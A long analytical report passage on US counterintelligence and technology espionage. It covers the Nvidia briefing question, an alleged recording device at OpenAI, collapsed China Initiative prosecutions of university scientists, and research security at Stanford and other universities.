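Agents sometimes don't warn a target for that reason, or because the target may be a willing participant. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that in 2016 the FBI's counterintelligence chief decided against briefing Trump's campaign about suspected Russian contacts, because anyone there who was working with Russia could have hidden their activity. American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people who face murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but that duty does not cover espionage.

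No agency publishes how much staff time a defensive briefing takes. The conversation might need two agents for an hour or two, but most of the work comes before and after it. Analysts and linguists have to be confident that the foreign link is real. Investigators have to judge whether the target is already cooperating. If the evidence comes from an intercepted call, the agency that collected it has to agree on what the agents may reveal. Intelligence reports normally hide the names of Americans who appear in surveillance of foreigners, so an official may have to make a formal request just to learn who needs the warning.

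Afterwards, someone should interview the target at length and examine the target's phones. At a chip company, they would also need an engineer to judge what a rival could do with the information. This work could easily occupy a small team for several weeks, though that is a rough guess based on the steps involved.

Even a badly understaffed FBI could do that for the head of Nvidia. It sent 18 officers and agents to search Linwei Ding's home. Criminal cases against recruiters can take far more people. When the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in 2025 over alleged attempts to recruit American service members, the FBI's director credited four field offices and counterintelligence staff at headquarters.

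Warning everyone who needs it would be much harder. Defence contractors' reports alone alert the DCSA to thousands of foreign attempts a year, and most AI researchers work outside that reporting system. Companies also don't always think they get much from the help on offer. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the assistance is often one-sided.

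### The recorder at OpenAI

The OpenAI case began around 30 September 2026, when staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the allegations that prosecutors announced. Security cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. He left a bag in a different room that day, and security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms and calendars.

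Agents arrested him on 9 October. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. His lawyers asked the public to withhold judgment, and he has since pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026.

The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets, or settle the question of intent on which the espionage counts against Ding failed.

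Prosecutors have nevertheless alleged a foreign connection. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they say the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country. They also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to fly to Saudi Arabia in October. These allegations justify further investigation but fall short of showing that he was spying for the Saudi state. The royal family has thousands of members, and an official might buy tickets for a relative or a friend.

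In 2019, prosecutors in the same district charged two former Twitter employees and another man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. They alleged that the men had fraudulently accessed users' private information and passed it to Saudi officials. Prosecutors have not brought this charge against the OpenAI engineer. If investigators find that he was recording for someone in Riyadh, prosecutors could follow the Twitter case and charge him without having to put a value on OpenAI's secrets.

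OpenAI could see who had permission to enter the room, who had been near it and what was in the bag, but it had no obvious way to learn who had paid for an employee's family to fly abroad. Nothing public suggests that any agency suspected the engineer before OpenAI found the recorder.

### Too few people, or a decision not to act?

If the leaks are accurate, the Nvidia case is in one respect evidence of strong counterintelligence capacity. American agencies followed Alice Huang's contacts with the ministry, noticed her relationship with one of the most important executives in the country, and gathered shipping records on companies linked to her. Their warning then reached the president. Goldman asks whether the FBI and the CIA raised the alarm and, if so, whether someone suppressed it. The reported briefings suggest that someone did raise it, though not necessarily either of those agencies.

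Political reluctance is the best-supported explanation for what happened next. Raw Story's *'Where was the FBI?'* (2026) cites a report by CNN's Jamie Gangel that Jensen Huang's ties to Trump may have affected how the FBI handled the matter. Curlee says that someone ordered investigators not to look, but offers no direct evidence. Agents may also have preferred to keep watching the ministry's operation, which a warning could have made impossible. Staff shortages since 2025 might have slowed the work in the months before Rubio's memo, but no official has cited them as a cause.

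The OpenAI arrest is a weak test of capacity for a different reason. The government made the arrest about nine days after company staff made the discovery, which is respectable, but OpenAI had supplied a device, video footage and a bag containing the suspect's identification. Neither this discovery nor the intelligence on Alice Huang seems to have required anyone who understood machine learning. That knowledge becomes useful when investigators have to judge how valuable the recordings were, or what a chip designer might have let slip. Investigators are still trying to find out whether the engineer was working for anyone, which is harder than arresting him.

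The two cases also cannot show how often agencies miss a threat, because both became public by chance, one when officials talked to reporters and the other when someone looked behind a television. The most useful missing fact about the Nvidia case is whether anyone at the FBI proposed a defensive briefing. If an agent did and a superior refused, more staff would not have changed the outcome. If nobody did, the bureau may have lacked the staff to follow up, or its agents may have expected a refusal.

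## Failed prosecutions of university scientists

Prosecutors described Google's technology well enough to persuade a jury, and then a sceptical judge, that Linwei Ding had stolen real secrets. They had done much worse in several earlier cases against university scientists. In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on a charge of sending China the design of a laboratory device, but his emails were about other equipment. Later cases against Anming Hu at the University of Tennessee and Gang Chen at MIT also collapsed. Both concerned grant paperwork, so a physicist on the FBI's staff would have been little help.

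### Xiaoxing Xi and the pocket heater

Xi is an expert on thin films of magnesium diboride, a compound that conducts electricity without resistance below 39 kelvin (about minus 234 degrees Celsius). The pocket heater, the device at the centre of the case, coats flat surfaces with the compound by evaporating the ingredients together. Xi's group had invented another method, hybrid physical chemical vapour deposition, which combines magnesium vapour with a gas containing boron, and published it in 2002.

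The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents Xi, gives the fullest account of his side in its *Second Amended Complaint* (2017), though no court has yet tested the allegations at trial. Xi says he bought a pocket heater in 2004 from a company belonging to one of the device's inventors. Two years later another firm, Superconductor Technologies, claimed to own the device and asked Xi to sign a promise not to reproduce it or pass it on. He signed, and prosecutors later accused him of breaking that promise.

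In May 2015 a grand jury indicted Xi on four counts of wire fraud, each based on one email he had sent to colleagues in China in 2010. In the first email, Xi confirmed that some technology had reached a Chinese laboratory and offered to help with it. Prosecutors took the technology to be the pocket heater. Xi says it was a tube-shaped heater he was developing with the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics to coat the inside of a hollow cavity, using his own published method.

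In the other three emails, Xi offered to help build a "world-class thin film laboratory" in China. The laboratory was for oxide films, which contain oxygen. Magnesium diboride films form only without oxygen, so a pocket heater would have been useless in that laboratory. Paul Chu, a physicist at the University of Houston, made this point in a sworn statement for the defence. He also asked a reporter for the American Physical Society's newspaper why anyone would steal a technology for a purpose it could not serve (Conover, 2015).

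The most damaging evidence seemed to be schematics that Xi had sent to scientists in China, which prosecutors said showed the inside of a pocket heater. About a dozen agents, some with guns drawn, arrested Xi at home just after dawn on 21 May 2015. He faced up to 80 years in prison. Temple put him on leave and removed him as head of the physics department, and for months he could not enter his laboratory.

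Xi spotted the mistake as soon as he saw the evidence. "I knew that they were mixing things up," he said in a New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *U.S. drops charges that professor shared technology with China*. His lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, sent the diagrams to outside scientists. One of them, Ward Ruby, said that he had helped to invent the pocket heater and that the diagrams didn't show one. David Larbalestier of Florida State University's magnet laboratory read about 300 pages of emails and told Conover it was "obvious that it's not the Pocket Heater".

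The government had misidentified what Xi sent and had also overrated the device it thought was involved. The indictment called that device revolutionary, but the experts said it was a modified version of existing equipment for making a different superconductor.

Zeidenberg presented all this to prosecutors on 21 August, and they moved to drop the charges on 11 September. Their filing cited only "additional information" and left them free to charge Xi again.

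### What the agent knew

Zeidenberg said in 2015 that the government had apparently never consulted an expert before going to the grand jury. If so, the problem was simply a lack of expertise. Xi gave a more troubling account in the lawsuit he filed in 2017.

In his first complaint, Xi alleged that the lead agent, Andrew Haugen, did not understand the science and had failed to ask qualified scientists. Xi's lawyers then changed the claim, alleging in the final version that one of the pocket heater's inventors had told Haugen that the diagrams showed Xi's own process, and that Haugen went ahead anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellees* (2022) points out this change and argues that Haugen made, at most, an innocent mistake about a complicated technology.

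Xi's lawyers had a legal reason to revise the complaint, because carelessness alone does not violate the Constitution. But the two versions of events would also require different remedies. The FBI needed a physicist if Haugen didn't understand the diagrams, but if an inventor had already corrected him, it needed someone with the authority to stop the case when an expert disagreed with the agent. No court has decided which version is true, and the first judge pointed out that Xi's lawyers had not specified in the complaint when Haugen allegedly learned of his error.

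That judge threw out nine of the ten claims in 2021. He found no precedent clearly giving a suspect the right to have an expert check the technical evidence before charges. In May 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that Xi could not sue Haugen personally, but revived his family's claims for damages against the government because officials have no discretion to violate the Constitution. The court relied on Xi's allegations, which he still had to prove, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Appellate court revives suit from Temple professor falsely accused of spying* (2023). The court rejected his claim of ethnic bias because he had offered too little detail to support it.

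The case, *Xi v. Haugen*, is still going. Its docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists an April 2026 order setting new deadlines and a letter to the court in May, eleven years after the arrest. Xi once ran nine research projects. In 2023 he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had one other person working with him and was limiting himself to one government grant at a time.

### The China Initiative

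Xi's arrest came during a sharp rise in prosecutions. Cases under the Economic Espionage Act grew by more than 30 per cent in 2013 and by a further 33 per cent in the first nine months of 2014, according to BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017). More than half of the economic espionage indictments between 2013 and spring 2015 were connected to China. Over a ten-month period, prosecutors dropped charges against Xi, the government hydrologist Sherry Chen and two biologists at the drug company Eli Lilly. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee had already given Chinese American scientists a reason for distrust. Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist, spent nine months in solitary confinement before most of the case against him collapsed in 2000.

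In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions made China a formal priority through the China Initiative. Under it, prosecutors were to identify important trade secret cases and develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers and others who were not intelligence officers but might pass on technology. The initiative also covered foreign investment, supply chains and unregistered lobbying. William Evanina, who headed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center at the time, later said the name reflected the workload, because 92 per cent of the investigations involved China. His remarks are in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Agency Responses* (2025), the record of a workshop on research security.

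The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so outsiders had to make their own counts. The best is a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021, compiled from court records and the department's web pages. It lists 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them.

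Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government. Another 23 were what the department called research integrity cases, in which prosecutors mostly accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs, grants or income from universities and funders. These made up a growing share of new cases as the initiative went on. A professor who hides a second salary may well have done something wrong, but the contract and disclosure form used as evidence don't show whether any research secret has left the laboratory, and university research may not involve any secrets.

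### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Hu, a nanotechnology researcher and Canadian citizen born in China, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. Agents arrested him in February 2020. Prosecutors said he had hidden a part-time position at Beijing University of Technology while receiving money from NASA, which American law bars from funding joint work with China or Chinese institutions.

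The investigation began as a search for a spy. Agents followed Hu and his son for nearly two years and pressed Hu to become an informant. They found no espionage, and prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements. At the trial in June 2021, the FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku conceded that he had falsely told the university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military, the Knoxville News Sentinel reported. Sadiku had based part of his case on a rough machine translation of a Chinese document. He also admitted using false information to get Hu onto the no-fly list.

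The jury could not agree, and Judge Thomas Varlan declared a mistrial. The government planned to retry Hu, but in September 2021 Varlan acquitted him on every count, finding that no rational jury could conclude Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university later gave Hu his job back.

Chen, a mechanical engineer and American citizen, never went to trial. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a grant application to the Department of Energy and failing to report a foreign bank account. They also pointed to about $19 million from a Chinese university. MIT's president replied that most of that money was part of an agreement with MIT itself to benefit a whole department.

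The grant charges failed because Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the department's rules had not required Chen to disclose the affiliations at the time, and that it would have given him the money even if he had, according to press reports. An early conversation with the department might have settled the point. In January 2022 the new US attorney in Boston, Rachael Rollins, dropped the whole case, saying that the government could no longer prove it. Chen told The New York Times that month that he had built a reputation and given the government what it wanted, but "in the end, you're treated like a spy". He said he was too frightened to apply for federal funding again.

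Andrew Lelling, the former US attorney who had charged Chen, wrote in December 2021 that the initiative had lost its focus and that the department should close parts of it to avoid frightening off legitimate collaboration.

### The case for the initiative

China does steal technology, and some of the initiative's convictions have held up on appeal. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China and then asked him for information about the company's jet engine parts. GE worked with the FBI, which used the engineer's correspondence to draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. In 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2024. With an early lead and a cooperative company, the FBI was able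 to run a proper counterintelligence operation.

An appeals court also upheld the economic espionage convictions of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings, but ordered the judge to reconsider her sentence. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, two researchers at a children's hospital in Ohio, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets about isolating tiny particles that cells release. They had set up a company in China to sell the method.

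There is also a case for prosecuting scientists who hide foreign funding, because a hidden contract can be the only visible sign that a foreign state is paying for access to their work. Evidence of what the state asked for is usually in China, as prosecutors found when they tried to prove what Ding intended. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying about his Chinese funding and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. The best-known defendant, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, concealed a contract with a Chinese university worth up to $50,000 a month and lied to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. A jury convicted him in December 2021. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, and the concealment was serious. But prosecutors did not accuse him of giving away secrets, and the judge let him serve his sentence at home.

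Evanina also rejects the charge of profiling. He told the National Academies workshop that the FBI opens cases when universities send it information and doesn't search for them by ethnicity. That is a weak safeguard if the information is poor. Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer, says in a lawsuit against the University of Kansas that the university reported him because of an anonymous accusation of espionage, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former professor sues KU after university accused him of Chinese espionage* (2026). Prosecutors charged Tao over his disclosures, and a jury convicted him on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court threw out the fourth in 2024.

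### Why it ended, and what replaced it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said that a review had found no evidence of bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping cases under China's name had encouraged a belief that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He gave his division closer control over academic cases and said that civil or administrative penalties would often be enough. John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, told a National Academies workshop that the reasons for ending the initiative included complaints of discrimination, a climate of suspicion and very few prosecutions.

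Evanina told the same workshop that the initiative had never really ended and was operating under another name. He said investigative leads about foreign interference in science had risen by 25 per cent since 2020 and that twice as many agents and lawyers were working on such cases. He gave no underlying figures. If he is right, the FBI had more staff for this work after the initiative officially ended than during it.

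Republicans in Congress have tried to bring the programme back. The House passed a bill in September 2024 to create a similar office called the "CCP Initiative", after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not act on it. In 2025 House appropriators urged the department to restore the original programme, but negotiators left that request out of the final spending agreement in January 2026.

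Meanwhile, the government has turned to civil settlements, in which a university pays and nobody goes to prison. A National Science Foundation (NSF) official told the workshop that such settlements had outnumbered criminal prosecutions for several years. In September 2026, Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million over its failure to disclose researchers' Chinese affiliations in applications to NASA and the NSF (del Guidice, 2026, *Ohio State pays $2.1M settlement*). Civil cases require less proof and do far less damage to a researcher who turns out to be innocent. They also make the university pay for bad record-keeping, which it can fix.

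### The effect on scientists

The most-cited evidence on the initiative's effects is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), for which Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, when the Hu and Chen cases were recent. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them.

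Frightened scientists may be over-represented in the survey, because respondents chose whether to answer and an advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped to run it. A separate 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, included a comparison group. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. A general dislike of government among academics cannot explain a gap that wide.

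To measure actual departures, Xie and colleagues also used publication records to find scientists with Chinese names who had started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. Annual departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and the rise was faster after 2018. The China Initiative probably contributed, but so did the pandemic, visa restrictions and generous offers from Chinese universities, and the method cannot separate their effects. Any departures the initiative caused could have undermined its aim of stopping knowledge from reaching China.

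There is less evidence on whether the cases themselves were biased. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim examined a sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, using names to estimate defendants' ethnicity. About 22 per cent of defendants with Asian names were never convicted of spying or another serious crime, twice the rate for defendants with Western names. This gap is consistent with prosecutors charging Asian defendants on weaker evidence, but the sample is small and the comparison doesn't account for differences in the kinds of cases.

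### Which mistakes a specialist could have prevented

A technical specialist could almost certainly have prevented Xi's indictment, if somebody had listened. The two materials could not be made under the same conditions, the inventor was available, and Larbalestier needed only 300 pages of emails to reach a firm view. Reviewing them would take perhaps a few days, while the investigation involved secret surveillance orders and a dawn raid. Larbalestier told Conover that prosecutors should check such details with experts before they bring charges. An FBI physicist would have needed only enough knowledge to see that the question was open and whom to ask, not expertise in this area of superconductivity.

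The same mistake is easy to make in machine learning, because two training programs that use the same free software can look alike to an outsider.

In Hu's case, a competent linguist could have corrected the translation, and a supervisor should have asked why two years of surveillance with no sign of spying had ended in a dispute about a university form. Chen's case needed a grants official who knew what the Energy Department's form had required in 2017. Neither prosecution depended on a misunderstanding of nanotechnology or heat transfer, so hiring more scientists would have made little difference to either.

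Charging policy explains more of the academic cases than technical ignorance does. Once the Justice Department made Chinese ties a priority, agents looked closely at researchers with such ties, found gaps in their paperwork, and had a reason to treat those gaps as crimes. Researchers with undisclosed German or French positions attracted much less attention, so nobody knows how common such gaps were. This focus can produce a disproportionate number of defendants with Chinese ties even if no agent dislikes Chinese people, which may be why Olsen's review found no bias while so many scientists felt certain of it.

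## Stanford and the protection of academic machine learning groups

After the cases against Xiaoxing Xi, Anming Hu and Gang Chen collapsed, many scientists complained that the FBI was watching universities too closely, but the complaint at Stanford University in 2025 was that there was too little scrutiny. In May of that year, the Stanford Review, an independent, right-leaning student newspaper, reported that China was running a widespread intelligence operation on campus, with artificial intelligence among its main targets. No court or agency has publicly confirmed this. The best evidence in the story concerns people who study China, not machine learning researchers, whose groups intend to publish most of their work.

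### The approaches to students

The Stanford Review's *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* describes how a man calling himself Charles Chen posed as a Stanford student and contacted a woman the newspaper called Anna. He asked whether she spoke Mandarin, urged her to visit Beijing and sent pictures of a bank balance to show that he could pay. He advised her to stay no more than 144 hours to avoid visa scrutiny, and to write to him only on the Chinese version of WeChat, which the Chinese authorities monitor. He also knew things about her that she had never told him. Experts who advised her thought he probably worked for the Ministry of State Security.

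*'Prime Target'* (Roberts, 2025) reports that Chen had also contacted Elsa Johnson, who co-wrote the article with another student. Johnson is majoring in East Asian studies and had worked as a research assistant at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. She told her story to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce on 26 March 2026. Her account closely matches Anna's, including a public comment asking her to delete screenshots, so the two should not count as independent accounts.

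Johnson testified that Chen had approached at least ten female students since 2020, according to *Stanford University Student Testifies to Congress* (Gifford, 2026). She said Hoover put her in touch with the FBI, which told her the previous semester that Chinese agents were monitoring her on campus and watching her family. After she published articles about Chen, she received threatening calls, including one in Mandarin that mentioned her mother. If her account is right, the FBI gave a student the kind of warning that no agency gave Nvidia's chief executive. But the FBI has not commented publicly on her case, and IBTimes UK's *Chinese Spies 'Targeted US College Women For Years'* notes that the link between Chen and the ministry is her allegation, not an FBI finding.

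### The claim about AI research

The evidence on machine learning is much thinner. Unnamed faculty members told The Stanford Review that people with no formal intelligence role were collecting sensitive technology for China, particularly in AI and robotics. They supposedly sought methods, software, unpublished conclusions and details of how laboratories organise their work. An unnamed expert said a "select number" of the roughly 1,129 Chinese students at Stanford were reporting to the Communist Party. The article gives no example of a model, dataset or result that left a Stanford group this way.

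Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people between July 2024 and April 2025, most of whom insisted on anonymity. People with relatives in China have good reason to want it, and the reporters say they looked for corroboration. Still, readers cannot tell whether several sources were repeating the same rumour. Some of the reasoning is also weak. For example, one faculty member inferred from a former student's claim about Edinburgh that Chinese students at Stanford have handlers.

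The only espionage case the article names is that of Chen Song, a visiting researcher whom prosecutors accused in 2020 of hiding her ties to the Chinese military to get a visa. Her field was neurology. The article leaves out that prosecutors later dropped the charges. Even *Stanford Review Uncovers Alleged CCP Espionage Operation on Campus* mentions this, and it is a sympathetic account from Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group.

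The newspaper's claim about Chinese government scholarships is better supported. It says that the China Scholarship Council funds about 15 per cent of Chinese students at American universities and requires them to report regularly on their research to Chinese diplomats. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already found, from translated agreements, that the council ties its students to research goals set by the state. A student who describes work that will soon be public has probably stolen nothing, but an intelligence service might still learn from the report who works on what and who will soon have access to more valuable work.

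The reporters defined spying as secretly collecting information about enemies or competitors, and said they did not mean it in a legal sense. Hoover fellows Larry Diamond, Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin objected to this loose definition in *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*, a letter to the editor in The Stanford Review. They agreed that Stanford was a prime target, but warned that applying the word espionage "too broadly risks flawed prosecutions". Pottinger and Turpin had worked on China policy in the first Trump White House, and Turpin was one of the article's few named sources, so they are hard to dismiss as naive about Beijing.

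Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) said the university was looking into the reports and had contacted federal law enforcement. It also said Stanford does no classified or secret research and has a university-wide process for reporting threats to research security. The College Fix, a conservative higher education news site, called this a denial, but Stanford did not say the allegations were false.

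Johnson told Congress that she had faced a foreign intelligence operation "with no institutional support" and that Stanford had no system for reporting foreign governments' intimidation of students. A university spokeswoman told Gifford that Stanford had contacted the FBI, that its Research Security Office had contacted Johnson, and that a tip line existed. Both accounts may be true, since a tip line can help the university gather information without providing anyone to help a student who is getting threatening calls.

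### What a machine learning group has to lose

William Hannas of the Georgetown centre says in *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) that California attracts Chinese intelligence partly because it offers access to innovations "at their earliest stages". That stage is short in academic machine learning, so a thief who takes a draft paper may gain only a few weeks. Many groups also release their code, though they rarely publish the failed experiments and training logs that would save a rival time. The theft of most of this material would not justify an FBI investigation, but the theft of a newly discovered way around the safeguards of a widely used AI model might, if the developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

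Stanford's computing power is a valuable target. Its Marlowe cluster has 248 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that the United States barred from export to China in 2022. Someone who borrows a student's login can use these chips without smuggling any. This is also the easiest misuse to detect, because the cluster's records show which account ran a job, for how long and from where.

Companies sometimes give academic groups confidential data or early access to a model. In these cases, a university laboratory comes closest to holding the kind of secret that Linwei Ding took from Google, and its security is often far weaker than Google's.

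The people may matter most, because a doctoral student might be a year away from a job at Anthropic or OpenAI. A recruiter who befriends that student on campus could later have a source inside the company without accessing any university files. The university would see nothing wrong, and the company would have no record of how the friendship began. Charles Chen's alleged targets studied China, but the same approach would work on a machine learning student.

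### Why openness makes theft hard to define

Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Export controls largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish. Trade secret law is little help either, because a group that leaves its code in a folder open to every visitor would struggle to show it took reasonable measures to keep the code secret.

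The same habits make theft hard to notice. Students in a university group use their own laptops and personal cloud storage, and share drafts with collaborators abroad. An investigator who found a large download to an account in Beijing might not be able to tell whether it belonged to a spy or a co-author. At Google, the rules forbade Ding from moving internal files to a personal account, so anyone who checked could see that each upload was a breach.

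A complaint from Congress shows how easily people can confuse the two questions. On 19 February 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Chuck Grassley, wrote to NASA and the FBI about research with Chinese partners. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* (2026) quotes them calling universities "soft targets". One paper they raised with the FBI had only Stanford and Chinese co-authors, acknowledged NASA funding and credited a Chinese university's supercomputing centre. The researchers may have broken the NASA funding restriction at issue in Anming Hu's case, but they had disclosed all of these links in the published paper, so identifying them did not require counterintelligence work.

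Universities could help investigators by deciding in advance what should not be shared. A professor could list a company's unreleased model, the accounts on the computing cluster and any result the group is withholding for safety reasons. The list would be short for most groups and empty for many. Investigators could check a suspicious download against it, and everyone else would remain free to collaborate.

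### Who is there to notice

The FBI deals with campuses mainly through its field offices, which build on outreach that began in 2002. The bureau does not publish how many agents do this work or how many of them understand machine learning. In 2018 it dissolved a national board through which it had met university presidents. Some of its direct contact with students has come across as suspicion rather than outreach. ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019) reported that agents had questioned at least five Americans who had attended a master's programme at Peking University, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had co-opted them. Former students of that programme are also the people recruiters are most likely to approach, and the FBI would want them to report it.

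Johnson reached the bureau because she worked at Hoover, where people knew whom to call. A computer science student with no such contacts might block the account and tell nobody. An opening statement at a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) urged federal agencies to give university administrators usable intelligence and guidance for telling legitimate contact from manipulation. The guidance would help most if it also reached students.

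University research security offices handle more of the daily work. Cassandra Farley, senior director of the University of Florida's office, told the March hearing that it screens research hires, reviews their foreign ties and monitors international travel, according to Lokmat Times. She said that running the programme centrally let the university's leaders oversee it, The Daily Signal reported. The University of Michigan's interim president described more background checks, better data protection and closer work with federal agencies. These checks are good at finding a second job or an undeclared trip, but they would not reveal that a student with a clean record had copied a training run.

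There is no national count of the staff in these offices. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, estimated in 2022 that new federal disclosure rules alone would cost universities more than $50 million in the first year. Much of that money pays for collecting and checking forms.

### The federal rules

Those rules come from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021. Researchers who apply for federal grants must disclose their other jobs, their funding and any part in a foreign talent programme. This requirement gives the government grounds to penalise a scientist who hides a Chinese contract, as Charles Lieber did. It would not have exposed Charles Chen, because the forms do not require anyone to report a stranger's offer of a free flight to Beijing.

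The memorandum also told funding agencies to require research security programmes at universities that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research money, a threshold the Biden administration later defined as a three-year average. The programmes must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, awareness of insider threats and, where appropriate, training in export controls. Nearly six years later, universities were still waiting for the final requirements, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026).

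The cybersecurity part is especially vague. Biden's science office told universities to make their programmes "consistent with" a report from the government's standards institute, but that report lists resources rather than requirements. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, and a partnership of universities and funding agencies therefore drafted their own practices between May 2025 and February 2026. They want each university to write a plan that assigns responsibilities, explains how the university manages risk and considers 14 basic security controls. The university would update the plan at least every three years, and lead researchers would confirm with each grant proposal that their teams understood their duties. A federal working group has recommended the practices, and EDUCAUSE Review says agencies may adopt them.

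Universities can also get help from the SECURE programme, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the NSF funds. In 2024 the NSF committed $67 million to it over five years. The SECURE Center, led by the University of Washington, received $50 million to share information about threats and offer advice and training. The other $17 million went to a data analysis arm led by Texas A&M University, and the Hoover Institution is building data and tools for the programme. The total is a little over $13 million a year to cover every field of science at every American university. The SECURE Center can warn a university about a pattern of approaches, but it has no power to investigate anyone.

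Since late 2025 the NSF has also required researchers to certify that they have recently taken research security training. SECURE offers a version that takes about an hour and covers disclosure, risk and international collaboration. It does not teach security officers to read training logs, and none of the elements listed in NSPM-33 requires knowledge of machine learning. Universities have an advantage over the FBI because a security officer at Stanford can ask a specialist on campus. The officer still has to recognise when a question is technical and choose a specialist with no stake in the answer.

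Other recent federal measures have concentrated on money and partnerships, and a university could comply with all of them and still not notice a stolen login. The House passed the Deterrent Act in March 2025 to make universities disclose more foreign gifts and contracts, and Tim Walberg, the education committee's chairman, cited the Stanford investigation when he called for the bill to become law. In May 2026 lawmakers wrote to universities including Georgia Tech after an Education Department report on foreign attempts to influence them (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). In October the Pentagon said that all 30 universities it had audited had cut ties with foreign organisations of concern. A White House strategy in August called for new ways to safeguard research (Graham, *White House S&T strategy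 calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, 2026).

### Whether to put more agents on campus

Those who want a stronger federal presence argue that universities cannot match a foreign intelligence service. At the March 2026 hearing, Burgess Owens, a Republican from Utah, called for tougher measures to arrest and prosecute foreign adversaries on campus and anyone who helps them. Johnson's experience supports a narrower version of the argument, since Stanford could offer her advice but only the FBI could tell her that foreign agents were watching her.

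Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, thought the threat was exaggerated. She said in *ECESE Ranking Member Bonamici Delivers Opening Statement on Rising Costs* that universities already had processes to deal with it and "seem to be doing a decent job". She based this on written testimony, much of it from university administrators describing their own programmes. But she was right that the harm to students was hard to measure. In September 2026 Rice University announced NSF funding for what it called the first national survey of foreign influence in higher education.

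Others fear the countermeasures more than the espionage. In July 2025 two Stanford physicists, Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, wrote to House appropriators to oppose reviving the China Initiative. More than 1,000 faculty members and six Nobel laureates backed them, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *AASF Stands with Over 1000 University Faculty & 6 Nobel Laureates* (2025). John Yang, who leads a civil rights group, argued in *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) that enforcement should follow evidence, not ethnicity. Neither argument rules out having an agent whom students know and trust.

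Diamond, Pottinger and Turpin want vigilance, but they also warn that America must not drive away the best graduate students. Doing so could greatly harm American machine learning, because many of the field's leading researchers come from China. Nobody has published an estimate of the losses from theft at academic groups. They could be substantial, but most of the groups' work will be public within months anyway, whereas the country loses decades of future work when a researcher leaves.

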